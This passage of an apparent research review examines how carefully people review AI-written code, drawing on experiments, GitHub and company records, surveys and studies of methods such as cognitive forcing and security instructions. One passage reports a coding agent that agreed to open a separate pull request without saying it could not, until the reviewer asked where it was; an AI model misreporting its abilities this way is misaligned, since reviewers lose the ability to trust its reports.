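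| Iannone and colleagues | 93 | Eight patches of 18 to 83 changed lines, in up to 75 minutes | No, because all the patches worked |
| Butler and colleagues | 447 | Four short pieces of code, in about 30 minutes with questionnaires | No |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 86 | Ten assertions, in 45 to 60 minutes | Yes |

The most important difference may be that participants had nothing else to do. People in Parasuraman's flight simulator became complacent only when they had other work, and reviewers usually have other work too. So even if AI labels don't make people careless when reviewing is their only task, reviewers may still become complacent about AI-written code at work.

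Mistakes were also common in these experiments. Half of the assertions were wrong, and three of Butler's four pieces of code had bugs. Participants who found one fault had good reason to look for another, whereas serious faults may be rare in a reviewer's ordinary work.

A single session also can't show how people's reactions change over months. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats the experiment by Tang and colleagues as strong evidence for labelling AI-written code, but warns that it used short fragments in a laboratory. Results may differ with large diffs, persistent queues and experienced teams. In Khojah's experiment, the label made a few segments stand out. If agents write most of a team's code, nearly every change will have the label, and reviewers may stop noticing it.

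Some of the differences could make ordinary review more careful. Participants knew that a mistake would harm nobody, whereas a reviewer at an online shop may face angry customers if the payment fix charges them twice. Khojah's participants had no tests to run, and Butler's could not ask the author a question. People at work can usually run tests and ask the author questions, and they often know the program well enough to see that a short change is dangerous.

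Researchers could test reviewers in more realistic conditions by copying the method Evans and colleagues used with radiologists. They could slip changes with known faults into a company's normal review queue, a few at a time over several months, and randomly label each one as AI-written or human-written. The company would have to block the faulty changes from merging even if a reviewer approved them. The researchers could then count how many faults reviewers missed under each label when they were busy, had a deadline, and did not know which changes were part of the test.

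## What project and company records show about review

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in popular GitHub projects (*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*). They found no recorded review for 61.4% of them, and only AI reviewers for another 22.7%. The records show people helping to review only about one in six.

These figures alone don't show that reviewers neglect agents' work. Duma and colleagues treated any pull request without review comments as unreviewed, so the 61.4% includes an unknown number that reviewers approved without commenting. The figure should also be compared with a baseline for human-written code, because many projects merged such code without a recorded review before coding agents existed.

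### Agents' and people's pull requests in the same projects

To make the comparison fairer, the researchers included only projects for which they had pull requests by both agents and people. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests (9,616) | People's pull requests (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By AI reviewers only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
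| By people and AI reviewers | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| By people only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

In these projects, agents' pull requests were slightly more likely than people's to get some kind of review. A person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. But people were the only reviewers for about 6% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 17% of the people's.

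The other 23,980 pull requests by agents came from projects with no human-written pull requests in the data, and 74% of them had no recorded review. The high overall figure therefore comes mainly from those projects. Some of those projects may have a single developer who directs an agent, with no colleague to review the result, but Duma and colleagues did not test this. They also did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

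Human comments on agents' and people's pull requests differed more than human participation did. Instructions to an AI agent made up 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests and 2% of those on people's. Excluding those instructions and messages to other automated tools, people wrote about 0.43 comments per agent pull request and 0.74 per human one.

That gap probably overstates the difference in scrutiny. If a reviewer noticed the double charge in the payment fix and told Copilot to fix the retry, the comment would count as an instruction, while a comment saying only "LGTM" ("looks good to me") would count as review. With all human comments included, the averages are 0.66 and 0.79.

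None of these averages includes reading that left no trace in the record.

### How the choice of comparison changes the answer

Other analyses of public projects have been just as sensitive to method. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* analysed GitHub activity and found that agents' pull requests got fewer reviews and less discussion than people's, and that projects merged them several times faster. Other, equally reasonable analyses of the data reversed these differences.

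In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that AI companies should test whether developers understand the work they are responsible for. As part of their case, they analysed merged pull requests from 2,135 open-source AI repositories. Between October 2025 and June 2026, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, roughly the same share as in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. The rate was usually lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor.

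Weighting matters because a few people submit a large share of all pull requests. Suppose colleagues review 70% of one contributor's 90 AI-written pull requests and 90% of another's 10. They have then reviewed 72% of all the pull requests, but the average of the two contributors' rates is 80%. The overall rate is more useful for judging how much AI-written code goes into a project unreviewed, and the average across contributors for judging whether reviewers treat a typical contributor differently for using AI. By that average, Bodkin and colleagues found no difference.

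The comparison may also hide a real gap, because people often use AI without leaving a trace. By the end of the period, Bodkin and colleagues detected AI use in 17% of pull requests, which they regard as a minimum. Their "non-AI" group probably included a lot of AI-written code, which would make the two groups look more alike.

Review was much less common for accounts that submit changes in bulk. The researchers found 42 accounts with at least 300 pull requests merged in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024, but less than 30% at the lowest point in the later period. Among repositories that were active throughout, the decline was smaller, to a median of 40%. The researchers chose these accounts by volume, regardless of signs of AI use, so the result links less review more directly to high volume than to AI.

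Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use and to 46% for the others. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests that reviewers are paying less attention. But the rate would also fall if reviewers wrote as many comments as before on more code. The median regular contributor submitted about 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024, and the same number of comments on that much code would give 35% of the old rate. So reviewers may have done about as much work in total as before, but much less per line.

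### A company where reviewers' load doubled

The most detailed evidence on volume comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at an unnamed mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity with AI within a year, measured by pull requests merged per engineer each month. The firm paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use.

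The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. Total pull requests had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share a human approved without comment stayed at around half.

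There were far more pull requests by the end, so these percentages don't necessarily mean that people did less reviewing. The table below applies the percentages to 100 pull requests before the increase and 310 after it. The results are approximate, partly because He and colleagues rounded some of the percentages.

| Human review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
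| Without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number they approved without comment nearly tripled, and the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer consistently wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers apparently handled most of the extra work by approving it without comment.

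Some of those silent approvals may have followed careful reading. By the end of the study, an AI reviewer had looked at most changes, often before a person did. Someone who read its comments and saw that the author had dealt with them might have had nothing to add. Late in the study, the company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the fall in coverage was due to company policy, not reviewers' neglect.

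The company did not get faster at reviews in which people write comments. Before the increase in volume, 90% of changes reviewed this way were finished within about 63 hours of the first commit. That time peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The figure for all pull requests fell after its peak in 2025, but mainly because fewer of them went through this slower kind of review.

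The rise in the number of changes may not have caused the fall in human review. He and colleagues had no similar company to compare this one with, and AI reviewers became common at about the same time as the number of changes rose, so their introduction might have reduced human review even without the extra changes. The company was also unusually keen on AI, so reviewers' workloads may not have grown as much elsewhere.

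People reviewed a smaller share of all pull requests, and the records suggest that they did not single out AI-written code for less attention. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After June 2025, those with the AI label were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and they received about 9% more human comments. The company's labels were not assigned at random, and developers may have chosen to use AI for particular kinds of work, but the result agrees with the experiments in which an AI label did not make reviewers measurably less careful.

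### More comments and longer discussions

Reviewers at Google also commented more on AI-generated changes. In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.52 million code changes made at the company between April 2025 and April 2026. Google's tools recorded, as developers worked, which parts of each change came from AI, so the researchers did not have to guess afterwards.

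The comparison of reviews covered only changes in C++, a programming language that Google uses where speed matters. AI-generated changes received 1.39 times as many comments as human-written ones and 1.92 times as many blocking threads, which are comments that the author must resolve before submitting the change. AI-generated changes also went back and forth between author and reviewer 1.24 times as often and took 1.19 times as long to merge.

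These ratios are not adjusted for size, and the AI-generated changes were much larger, with a median of 89 changed lines compared with 33. A change that is 2.7 times as long and gets 1.39 times as many comments has about half as many comments per line. This estimate is rough, since it combines a ratio of medians with a ratio of comment rates. Still, the AI-generated changes seem to have received more scrutiny per change but less per line. Neither measure is clearly better, because reviewers can sensibly read fifty lines of routine set-up code faster than five lines that charge a customer's card.

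Reviewers may also have commented more because the code was worse. AI-generated changes failed to build (turn into a working program) about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones. Even so, the blocking threads show that Google's reviewers were not approving AI-generated changes automatically.

Chen and Stratton (2026) found a similar pattern in the August version of *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, which uses records from 718 firms. Because the firms started using AI tools at different times, the researchers could compare those that had adopted them with those that had not yet. After firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that review had become a bottleneck, which kept some of the gains in coding from reaching the finished software. According to Woodruff (2026), in *Code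 Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, the November version of the paper covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, with data up to August 2026.

The records came from Jellyfish, an analytics company that also publishes a benchmark based on its own telemetry. Jellyfish (2026) says the benchmark covers more than 700 companies and 20 million pull requests.

Chen and Stratton's results are compatible with those of He and colleagues. Reviewers can write more comments on the changes they discuss while approving a growing number of other changes without comment. An average across hundreds of firms can also hide a few that have stopped reviewing much of their code.

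In open-source projects, review discussions of agents' code are slightly longer than those of human-written code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 review conversations attached to particular pieces of code in 300 GitHub projects. When a person began the review, conversations about agents' code had 11.8% more comments. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so the difference is about one extra comment in every five conversations.

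Some of those extra comments came from the agents. In about two thirds of the conversations about agents' code, the agent replied to the reviewer's first comments and the discussion continued. One reviewer asked an agent to move part of its work into a separate pull request. The agent agreed, and didn't say that it couldn't create one until the reviewer asked where it was. The conversation ran to 16 turns. An exchange like that takes up the reviewer's time, but the reviewer may not look at the code any more closely.

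Questions and other comments aimed at understanding a change also made up a smaller share of reviewers' opening comments on agents' code (17%) than on human-written code (31%). Reviewers of agents' code were more likely to suggest a change without asking a question or explaining what was wrong. They may have seen little point in asking an agent for its reasons, since its answer might not describe how it arrived at the code. But asking what happens when the payment company's reply gets lost is a good way to find the double charge, so reviewers who ask fewer questions may miss such faults.

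These conversations exist only where somebody commented, so they don't show how often reviewers said nothing. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) describes research by Khelifi and colleagues in which people intervened in a smaller share of pull requests from agents than of pull requests from people. But in every group, the median pull request had no comments on particular lines.

Farrag's own study looked for comments that required knowledge of the rest of the project. Among 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5% named something already in the project outside the proposed change, such as a function the author could have used. The method missed many such references, so the true share is probably higher. These comments were more common in larger projects, and Farrag found a similar pattern for human-written pull requests in most of the same projects. Reviewers of agents' code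 therefore do sometimes look beyond the diff, which they must do to notice that an agent has duplicated an existing function.

### Changes merged without revision

Another possible measure of scrutiny is the share of merged pull requests that were not revised after they were opened. A high share could mean that reviewers approved whatever they received, but some changes may have been good enough to need no revision. Reviewers often approved human-written changes without revision even before coding agents existed.

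A developer may also have had an agent revise its work several times before opening the pull request. Suppose she reads the payment fix, notices the missing idempotency key and has the agent add it first. The project's record would show a change accepted without revision, even though she had already prevented the double charge.

Looking only at merged changes adds a bias, because it leaves out the ones that reviewers rejected. If a reviewer rejects five bad pull requests and merges five good ones unchanged, the merged ones show no revisions, even though the reviewer rejected half of the pull requests.

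Revisions are not a reliable sign of safety either. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found that agents' pull requests with more commits were more likely to need a repair after merging. Within the same project, a pull request with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a repair. The extra commits probably didn't cause the faults, because difficult changes tend to need more work before merging and are also more likely to contain a fault that everyone missed.

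### What stable revert rates can show

If reviewers let more faults through, some of those faults should turn up later. The company that He and colleagues studied showed little sign of this. The share of pull requests it merged gradually fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because reviewers who had become too lenient would also approve most changes. Reverts are better evidence, because developers would have had to undo more changes if the company had started merging many that obviously broke its product. He and colleagues reasonably conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse.

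But developers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change, and decide to undo the change instead of repairing it. The double charge might go unnoticed for months. By then the shop might depend on the retry, and a developer would probably add the missing key instead of reverting the whole change. Agents may also reduce reverts by making repairs quicker to write, even if the number of faults stays the same.

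With 3.1 times as many pull requests, a slightly smaller share of reverts also still means many more of them in total.

He and colleagues therefore also looked at bug fixes. They estimated that developers' use of AI had increased their bug-fix pull requests 2.6 times by April 2026, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. This could mean that developers were creating more bugs or using AI to clear a backlog of old ones. They couldn't tell which, because they had no access to the company's bug reports.

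The researchers tested whether AI-written changes were especially likely to need repair soon afterwards. Within seven days of merging a change with the AI label, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which a faulty change would give them no reason to do. The increase in bug fixes therefore seems to reflect more activity overall rather than developers repairing their own work more often. The test is rough because the researchers could not see whether the bug fix and the earlier change involved the same files.

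The Google data are more direct evidence that revert rates can miss problems. Tran and colleagues found that developers reverted AI-generated C++ changes about 10% less often than human-written ones. Yet over the year, computing use grew by about 31% in functions containing mostly AI-generated code and 25% in mostly human-written functions. Memory use grew by 36% and 25%, respectively. The researchers compared functions that developers had edited to a similar extent, but the two groups may still have been doing different kinds of work. If AI-generated code was the cause, reviewers had approved code that worked but wasted resources. Nobody would urgently revert such code, although it could be expensive at Google's scale.

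### Repairs to agents' and people's changes

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched open-source projects for bug fixes that had been merged within 30 days after an earlier change and altered at least one of the same files. Two people judged whether each fix in a sample actually repaired the earlier change, and an AI model classified the rest. When the researchers checked a sample of the model's work, 90% of the fixes it had identified were genuine.

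Most of the possible repairs were unrelated to any fault in the earlier change. Of all the agents' pull requests, 22.9% had a later bug fix that touched the same files, but only 4.5% had one that repaired the change itself. Studies that count every later fix to the same file could therefore greatly exaggerate how often agents' code needs repair.

Within a month, projects had made verified repairs to 3.7% of the agents' merged pull requests (74 of 2,012) and 2.3% of people's from the same period (95 of 4,063). Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for an agent's change (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The agents' changes therefore needed repair more often, though the size of the difference is uncertain, and over 95% of the changes in each group had no verified repair.

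Reviewers may have been just as careful with agents' work and still let more faults through, because agents may have submitted more faulty changes. For example, if 10% of agents' changes and 6% of people's were faulty, and reviewers caught 60% of the faults in each group, 4% and 2.4% would get through. These numbers are invented, but the results are close to the observed rates. To tell whether reviewers were less careful or agents' changes were faulty more often, researchers would need to know how many faults reviewers caught before merging.

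The results also conflict less than they seem to with those from the two companies. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted repairs, while the most consistent results at the companies concerned reverts. They also studied pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, which came from much weaker agents than developers use now. Projects may also find faults in agents' changes sooner because developers using agents return to the same code sooner. In that case, some of the difference within 30 days would reflect quicker detection.

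The same agent that made the original change opened 69.6% of the repairs to agents' work. A person may have found the fault and asked for the repair, so this figure doesn't show that the agents noticed their own mistakes. Each repair is also another change to review, and a repair based on the same misunderstanding as the original could leave part of the fault in place.

Some faults last much longer than a month. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues describe research by Liu and colleagues, who used automated tools to find problems that agents had introduced into projects and found that 22.7% of them were still in the latest version of the code. Many such problems are minor, and developers may have decided that they weren't worth fixing. But automated tools can find only faults that they have rules for, and they would usually miss a retry that charges a customer twice because it resembles ordinary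 working code.

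## What developers say about trusting and checking AI code

Project records show that reviewers approve many changes without comment, but not what those reviewers were thinking. Researchers can ask about that in surveys. Rahman and colleagues put matched questions to 239 practitioners in 31 countries, once about pull requests written by people and once about pull requests generated mainly by AI. Each person answered both versions, so the differences can't come from one group being stricter than the other. Of the respondents, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests, and 49% had reviewed more than 40.

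### Lower trust, based on different cues

Before reading the code, 64.9% of respondents trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human ones, 24.3% trusted both equally, and 10.9% trusted the AI-authored ones more. On a scale from very low to very high, the typical respondent rated their trust in AI-authored pull requests one step lower than their trust in human ones. Experience in programming or reviewing made no clear difference.

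| Respondents' answers | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly after reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| If doubt remains, ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| If doubt remains, approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
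| If doubt remains, block approval until it is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Respondents also used different cues to judge AI-authored changes. For human-authored changes, 77.9% considered the author's track record and 72.5% considered how well the author knew that part of the program. For AI-authored changes, 57.5% considered the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, and only 32.3% considered the AI tool's reputation. Reviewers apparently still look for a person to trust, though a prompter's record can mislead them. More respondents considered the size of the change when it was AI-authored (57.7%) than when it was human-authored (45.0%). Size may be the better cue, because a small change is usually easier to check whoever wrote it.

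Asked directly, 61.1% of respondents said they required more evidence before approving AI-authored changes, while 27.6% required about the same and 11.3% required less. Respondents also relied less on tests as their main reason to approve AI-authored changes, which makes sense when the same agent may have written both the code and the tests, as with the payment fix. Yet when checking difficult logic, 65.0% said they ran or inspected the tests for AI-authored changes, compared with 52.1% for human-authored changes. Rahman and colleagues point out that a reviewer can use tests to investigate a change without treating them as enough to approve it.

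More than half of respondents said that their own reasoning usually convinced them to approve AI-authored changes, but fewer said they simulated the logic in their heads (46.2%, compared with 56.4%). The average number of checking methods did not rise either. Some reviewers may reason by experimenting instead, since running the code ranked higher among respondents' time priorities and the share who rewrote part of the logic rose from 11.1% to 20.5%. Others may have described the standard they think they should meet. Respondents ranked activities without reporting hours, so the answers don't show whether they spend more time on AI-authored changes overall.

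The question about remaining doubt asked what respondents would do if part of a change was probably right but they couldn't verify it in the time available. A reviewer of the payment fix would face this if she couldn't find out how the payment company handles a repeated request. If a colleague had written the change, most respondents would have asked for specific evidence or approved it with a note, but the most common answer for an AI-authored change was to block it.

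Reviewers also worried more about who was responsible for the code when an AI had written it. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause a review for 29.3% of respondents, compared with 14.6% when a person had written the change. Missing or weak tests were a reason for about 47% in both cases.

These differences may overstate the effect of AI authorship. The question about human-authored changes always came first, with the AI version on the same page, which may have encouraged people to exaggerate the contrast. Respondents also knew what the study was comparing and may have wanted to sound careful. And they may have been thinking of AI-authored changes that really were worse, in which case their lower trust would be justified.

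The researchers collected nearly 3,900 public e-mail addresses of developers from open-source projects and also advertised on LinkedIn, but received only 261 responses, some of them incomplete. Because the respondents were volunteers, people with strong opinions about AI code may have been more likely to answer. Developers who work only on private projects may have been less likely to hear about the survey.

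### Which pull requests deserve a reviewer's time

Reviewers can also act on distrust before they read any code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports other answers from the same 239 people, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Of the respondents, 77.8% said that more pull requests needed review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects.

Many respondents now set conditions for starting a review. Two thirds wanted an AI-authored pull request to pass its automated checks first, 56.9% wanted a clear description, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19.2% said they applied the same conditions to everyone. The most common reason to postpone or skip a review was a vague or generic AI-generated description, which 64.9% chose. About half chose very large changes that nobody had split up, and about half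 chose missing tests.

These conditions help reviewers avoid work that would be slow to check, but they don't select for correct code. The payment fix is short, has a clear description and passes its tests, so it would meet most of the conditions.

Even when the checks had passed, respondents were less willing to accept changes without further explanation if an AI had written them. The gap was largest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. 52.3% were likely to accept a person's refactoring, compared with 19.7% for an AI's. That caution is reasonable, because tests may not reveal that a refactoring has changed the program's behaviour. But the AI version of the question put more emphasis on the need for a human explanation, which may account for part of the gap.

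Respondents were less inclined to reject newcomers outright. If they suspected that a newcomer's submission was low-effort AI work, 55.6% would ask the contributor to show that they understood the change before reviewing it, and only 12.6% would close a pull request that looked like unedited AI output. An active GitHub profile impressed only 23.4% of respondents, while 82.4% gave a lot of weight to a professional response to initial feedback. The researchers argue that it is hard to respond well without understanding the change, though that may be less true now that an agent can write the reply.

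Many respondents thought the submitter should do the preparatory work. In 60.9% of the 128 usable answers about unequal effort, respondents said AI use was acceptable when the submitter understood the change, could validate it and took responsibility for it. In 43.0%, they complained that careless submissions pushed debugging and validation onto reviewers. One objected to a tool that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". A smaller group (17.2%) said only the quality of the code and the submitter's responsibility for it should matter, whatever tool had produced it.

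Rahman and colleagues call the work left to reviewers "reviewability debt", meaning the missing explanation, validation or ownership that somebody has to supply before a change is safe to merge. They did not measure how many hours this work takes. In 45.3% of the answers about effort, respondents described reviews of code with little visible human work as having become more like audits, with less teaching and more concern about whether the change was safe to merge.

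### Vendors' surveys of practice

Companies that sell code-checking tools have published the best-known figures on whether developers check AI code. Sonar surveyed 1,149 people, mostly software developers, in October 2025 for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). Sonar sells SonarQube, an automated code-checking tool, so it benefits if companies think AI code needs more checking. The report's last chapter promotes SonarQube.

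Sonar's main finding is that 96% of respondents did not fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. Both numbers depend on how Sonar grouped the answers. The 96% includes everyone except the 4% who completely agreed that they trusted the code, so it counts people who somewhat agreed. The 48% includes only people who completely agreed that they always checked their AI-assisted code, and leaves out another 27% who somewhat agreed.

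The headline of ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* therefore goes too far in saying that nearly half of developers don't check AI-generated code. It also says that 38% of developers don't check because reviewing AI code takes more effort. Sonar asked only whether reviewing AI code took more or less effort than reviewing code written by developers, and 38% said more and 27% said less.

Sonar asked developers about checking their own AI-assisted code before committing it, which normally happens before a colleague sees it, so the 48% doesn't measure code review either. A developer who skips this check may rely on the reviewer to find mistakes, while the reviewer assumes the developer has already checked it.

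Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027* reports that AI writes 65% of committed code, up from 42% in the previous survey, and that 76% of developers can't verify it fast enough.

The LeadDev AI Code Review Report surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and would benefit if companies decided that people can't keep up with reviewing AI-written code. According to Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it, but only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

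These answers are compatible because people can review code without fully understanding it. In the same survey, 58% said they understood the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Someone who understood only the intent of the payment fix would know that it resends a charge after a timeout, but could easily miss that it creates a second payment. However, the survey measured confidence rather than understanding, and programmers judging AI-written assertions were about equally confident whether the assertions were right or wrong.

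The respondents also disagreed about who is responsible when one AI agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Nearly half (48%) said the person who requested the change was accountable for how it behaved in use, while 14% chose the person who approved it. If reviewers expect the requester to take the blame, they have less reason to check the details.

Company rules may be stricter than actual practice. An earlier LeadDev report found that 57% of organisations required people to review all AI-generated code manually, but such a rule can't ensure that they read it closely.

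### Why people who distrust AI code may still check it lightly

Sonar's figures show that people can distrust AI code and still not check all of it. Only 4% of respondents fully trusted AI code, while 52% did not completely agree that they always checked it. Even if all of the 4% were among the 52%, that leaves 48% of respondents who neither fully trusted AI code nor completely agreed that they always checked it. Some of them may check nearly everything, because the question used the word "always".

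One possible explanation is that people describe what they intend to do. Reasoning through every critical case is easy to imagine for a single pull request but harder to do for the fortieth in a queue. Reviewers may also misjudge their own thoroughness, as the eye movements of Khojah's participants suggested. Researchers can't test this explanation with surveys unless they also observe the same people at work. Many of Rahman's respondents probably had public review histories, but the survey was anonymous, so nobody can compare their answers with those histories.

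Workload could also prevent people from acting on their distrust. In the LeadDev survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. At the company where the number of changes tripled, silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Among surveys, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* comes closest to testing whether people with longer queues check less. Rahman and colleagues found no robust link between the pressure respondents reported and the precautions they described, such as running code locally. But the test could easily have missed a real link, and respondents who mentioned a precaution may not take it every time.

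Distrust may also lead people to delay or refuse a change instead of reading it more closely. The surveys support this explanation most directly, because respondents said they would block AI-authored changes they doubted or postpone poorly described ones. Refusing a change can take a minute, while finding out how a payment company handles a repeated request may take an hour. Distrust could also affect project records, because a pull request that a reviewer distrusts and never gets to has no recorded review, just like one nobody cared about. But this explanation can't account for why people approve so many changes without comment.

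People may reasonably check AI code lightly when a mistake would do little harm, as in a prototype, even if they don't fully trust the code. In Sonar's 2026 survey, 88% of respondents said their teams used AI for prototypes and experiments, and 58% said their teams used it for business-critical software. Sonar asked about checking in general, so its figures don't show whether developers skipped checks mainly on prototypes.

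Respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* did distinguish between changes by risk, which fits this explanation. Once the automated checks had passed, 73.6% were likely to accept an AI's low-risk cleanup without further explanation, but only 5.4% were likely to accept its changes to security-sensitive code. Reviewers can only do this if they recognise which changes are risky, and 68% of the LeadDev respondents said reviewers did not consistently know which ones needed deeper scrutiny. A reviewer who took the payment fix for routine error handling might approve it quickly, even if she would have studied any change she knew affected how the shop charges its customers.

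## What makes human review more thorough

A reviewer who mistakes the payment fix for routine error handling needs something to make her think about payments before she approves it. Researchers have tested a few ways to do this in experiments. Other measures sound sensible but are still only proposals.

### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

People tend to avoid mental effort. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an analysis of more than 100 studies that found this across a wide range of tasks. A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that makes people think about a problem before they can accept an answer.

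Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI system suggested replacements, but it failed to recognise the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to decide first and could then revise their answer, had to click to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it.

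When the system was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion straight away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those with a forcing function. Forcing functions also raised the rate of correct choices from 8% to 27%. But people who had no AI help chose correctly 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing functions undid only part of the harm.

Across all the meals, forcing made almost no difference (57% right, compared with 56%). These averages imply that participants did slightly worse with forcing when the system was right. Forcing therefore makes most sense where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one, as with a double charge. It also has fewer mistakes to prevent if the AI is wrong less often than in this experiment.

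Users may also resist designs that force them to think. When the system was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The forcing designs were significantly less popular than the simple ones only among participants who enjoy demanding thinking. These participants rated the forcing designs 3.44 out of 5 and the simple ones 3.75, but they also got most of the benefit from the forcing designs.

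*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports later experiments, with 264 and 210 people, in which showing only part of an explanation also reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar. None of these experiments involved code. An equivalent for code review would be to have the reviewer write down, before she opens the diff, how a call to the payment company could fail. She would then be more likely to check what the code does when the reply gets lost.

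### Telling reviewers what to look for

A study of code review provides direct evidence that instructions matter. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review a change with two planted security faults. One exposed sensitive information in an error message. The other protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. The percentages below come from the researchers' counts.

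| Instructions | Participants | Found the exposed information | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security faults | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a checklist tailored to the change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

In the study by Braz and colleagues, security instructions alone raised the share of the two faults that reviewers found from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times. The paper reports that reviewers with these instructions were eight times as likely to find a fault, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The checklists did not add a detectable benefit.

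Reviewers without the instruction often said they had been concentrating on something else, such as the structure of the code. An instruction can direct attention, but reviewers also need to know which methods are unsafe. Those who had the instruction and still missed the weak password protection mostly said they lacked the knowledge, and one had considered MD5 and thought it a good choice.

Telling a reviewer to look for security faults might not help with the payment fix, because charging a customer twice isn't an obvious security problem. A better instruction would be to work out, for every call to another company's system, what happens if the connection fails at each stage. But a team can write such instructions only for the kinds of fault it has already thought of. Braz's participants also each did only one review, of code that contained the fault they were looking for. An instruction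 repeated on every pull request might soon lose its effect, especially if the fault is rare.

### Evidence from outside the code

Closer reading helps less if everything the reviewer reads depends on the same mistake. The agent wrote its code, tests and description on the assumption that a timeout means no payment went through, so the reviewer needs evidence from someone who has not made that assumption.

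One source of evidence is a test written from the specification by someone who has not seen the code. Its value depends on what the specification requires. If it requires the software to "resend the charge after a timeout", the faulty fix can pass. If it requires the software to "charge each order exactly once", the tester has a reason to build a stand-in for the payment company that charges the card and then drops the connection. The faulty fix would then charge the card twice and fail the test. The stand-in must also recognise repeated idempotency keys, as the real company does, or the correct fix would fail too.

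Someone who writes tests from the specification may still not think of the lost reply. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, models caught more faults when they wrote tests from the task description, but those tests still missed three quarters of the faults.

Partial reimplementation can also make review more thorough. The reviewer writes the riskiest few lines herself before reading the agent's version. If she knows payment systems, she will create one key and send it with both payment attempts, and the difference from the agent's code will be obvious, but if she assumes, like the agent, that a timeout means no charge, the two versions will agree and both will be wrong. This form of forced reflection is demanding and practical only for small, important pieces of code, and the evidence for it is indirect.

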